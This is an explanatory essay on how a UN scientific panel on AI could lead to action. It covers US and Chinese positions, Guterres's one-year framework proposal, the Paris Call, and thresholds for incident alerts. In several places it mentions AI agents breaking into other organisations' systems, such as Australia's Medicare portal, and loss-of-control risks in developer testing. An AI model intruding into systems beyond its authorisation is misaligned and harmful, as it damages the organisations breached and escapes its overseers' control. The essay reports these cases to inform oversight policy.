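The United States does not leave AI entirely to the market. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government up to 30 days' access to their most advanced models before release. His government also took two Anthropic models off the market for a time. An American official who believed a panel's warning would therefore have ways to act on it without anyone at the UN agreeing.

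### What China supports

China voted for the Panel and wants the UN to be the main channel for governing technology. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, repeated this position in a Security Council debate on 24 November, according to Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026). He also urged states to avoid "overstretching the concept of national security" and "erecting technological barriers", presumably referring to American limits on exports of advanced chips. China is also building its own institution, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it plans to base in Shanghai. Twenty-nine countries signed the founding agreement in July.

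The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN. This position is more helpful than the American one, but it is untested, because China risks little by supporting oversight while the United States blocks it. Fu also told the Council that states must not use technological advantage to interfere in each other's internal affairs, and a Chinese official could easily use that principle to keep inspectors out of a laboratory in Beijing. The test would be whether China lets outsiders examine its companies' unreleased models.

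### A warning that the host governments ignore

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%. If both governments disregard a warning, its value depends on who else can do something about the danger.

Potential victims can protect themselves from some dangers. After a warning that AI agents are breaking into other organisations' systems, a bank in Brazil can patch its software and restrict which accounts can reach its data. A hospital in Kenya can do the same if it has the staff. They don't need the American government's permission, so even a warning it openly rejected could save them a lot of money.

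When a test on a developer's own network risks loss of control, only the developer can stop it, and only the developer's government can readily make it do so. The EU can set conditions for models that companies sell in Europe, but it has little power over a model that OpenAI uses only internally. A panel's warning could still prompt a developer's staff or investors, or a state government such as California's, to act. But for this kind of danger, a panel loses most of its practical value if the American government ignores it, however good its science is.

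### Proposals to connect findings with action

On 23 November, Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The next day, he told the Security Council that the framework would need common baselines for frontier systems, common methods to evaluate and verify risks, and "credible and independent oversight", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He named the Panel and the Dialogue as the tools for building cooperation.

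Guterres's one-year deadline is ambitious for the UN, which took most of 2025 to agree on a four-page resolution about a panel with no powers. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the deadline. The United States has also said it will not accept the independent oversight he wants.

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and the sharing of alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

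Shared alerts could be the most useful part, because they would reach several governments at once. But a pledge with no deadline would have let OpenAI wait 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. The signatories could fix this without a treaty by agreeing on a deadline in hours and on what counts as a serious incident.

Governments could also agree in advance on thresholds that trigger consultation. If an AI agent broke into a system in another country, for example, officials from the countries involved would have to meet within a few days. They wouldn't have to agree on a particular response, which should make the idea easier for the United States to accept than Guterres's framework. The American channel with China could work this way if the two governments agreed on what counts as an incident.

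The threshold for calling an emergency meeting can be low because a meeting costs little compared with the damage it could prevent. If a meeting costs $1 million in staff time and disruption, and would prevent $100 million of damage if the danger is real, it is worthwhile at any probability above 1%. But at a probability near 1%, about 99 in 100 meetings would be unnecessary, and ministers would probably start sending their deputies after far fewer false alarms than that.

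### Would panels become political targets?

The main objection to these proposals is that governments and companies fight harder over a finding when it has consequences. The climate panel's deadlock over its timetable is good evidence for this, because the dispute is mainly about whether the reports will be ready for the 2028 review of climate action. If a sentence from the UN Panel could trigger a meeting on American AI companies, the American government would care much more about who writes it.

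Bengio's separation of truth from preferences is meant to prevent this, and it has partly worked. China and Russia both voted for the Panel's members, and might not have if the Panel could recommend rules. But staying silent on remedies did not win over the United States, whose companies matter most. The US government called the Panel an overreach before it had published anything.

The objection is strongest when the panel decides whether a threshold has been met, and weaker when the trigger is an event the victim can confirm. Australia, for example, did not need a panel of 40 experts to establish that an agent had entered its Medicare portal. Governments could leave the panel out of the trigger and ask it afterwards to explain the causes, which is roughly what the panel did with the Hugging Face breach. People would still dispute whether a break-in took place in borderline cases, but evidence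 can usually settle that.

### What slow synthesis is good for

A yearly report can be valuable even if it never warns anyone in time, partly because governments need common terms before they can agree on anything. At the moment they don't even share a name for the technology. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments on their new channel. The Chinese text refers to "AI incidents" and the American one to "SI incidents", because President Trump dislikes the word AI and prefers "super intelligence". That difference is harmless, but a disagreement over whether a near miss counts as an incident would not be. The two panels can help by agreeing on definitions, starting with loss of control, which they still define differently.

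Slow reports also help states that have few AI experts. The Global Solutions Initiative's *How to Make the UN's AI Modalities Resolution Count* notes that more than 100 countries have had little or no part in the AI talks led by the G7, the OECD and similar groups. Saint Kitts and Nevis has about 50,000 people and can hardly run an institute that tests frontier models, yet its ambassador will co-chair next May's negotiations. Without the Panel, she would have to depend on briefings from companies or larger governments, which have their own interests in the outcome. A broad, careful report that is six months old is probably more useful to her than an alert about last week's model.

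The last benefit is that an accepted account of the facts can support later agreements. At the July launch, an AFP reporter objected that the IPCC had also begun by describing the science, and that it hadn't worked. This is a little unfair, because governments drew on the IPCC's first report, finished in August 1990, when they negotiated the UN climate convention, which they adopted in May 1992. The convention set no binding limits on emissions, but the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement were both negotiated under it. The 21 months between the report and the convention were quick for a treaty, but at METR's current rate, the time horizon of AI models would double almost six times in that period.
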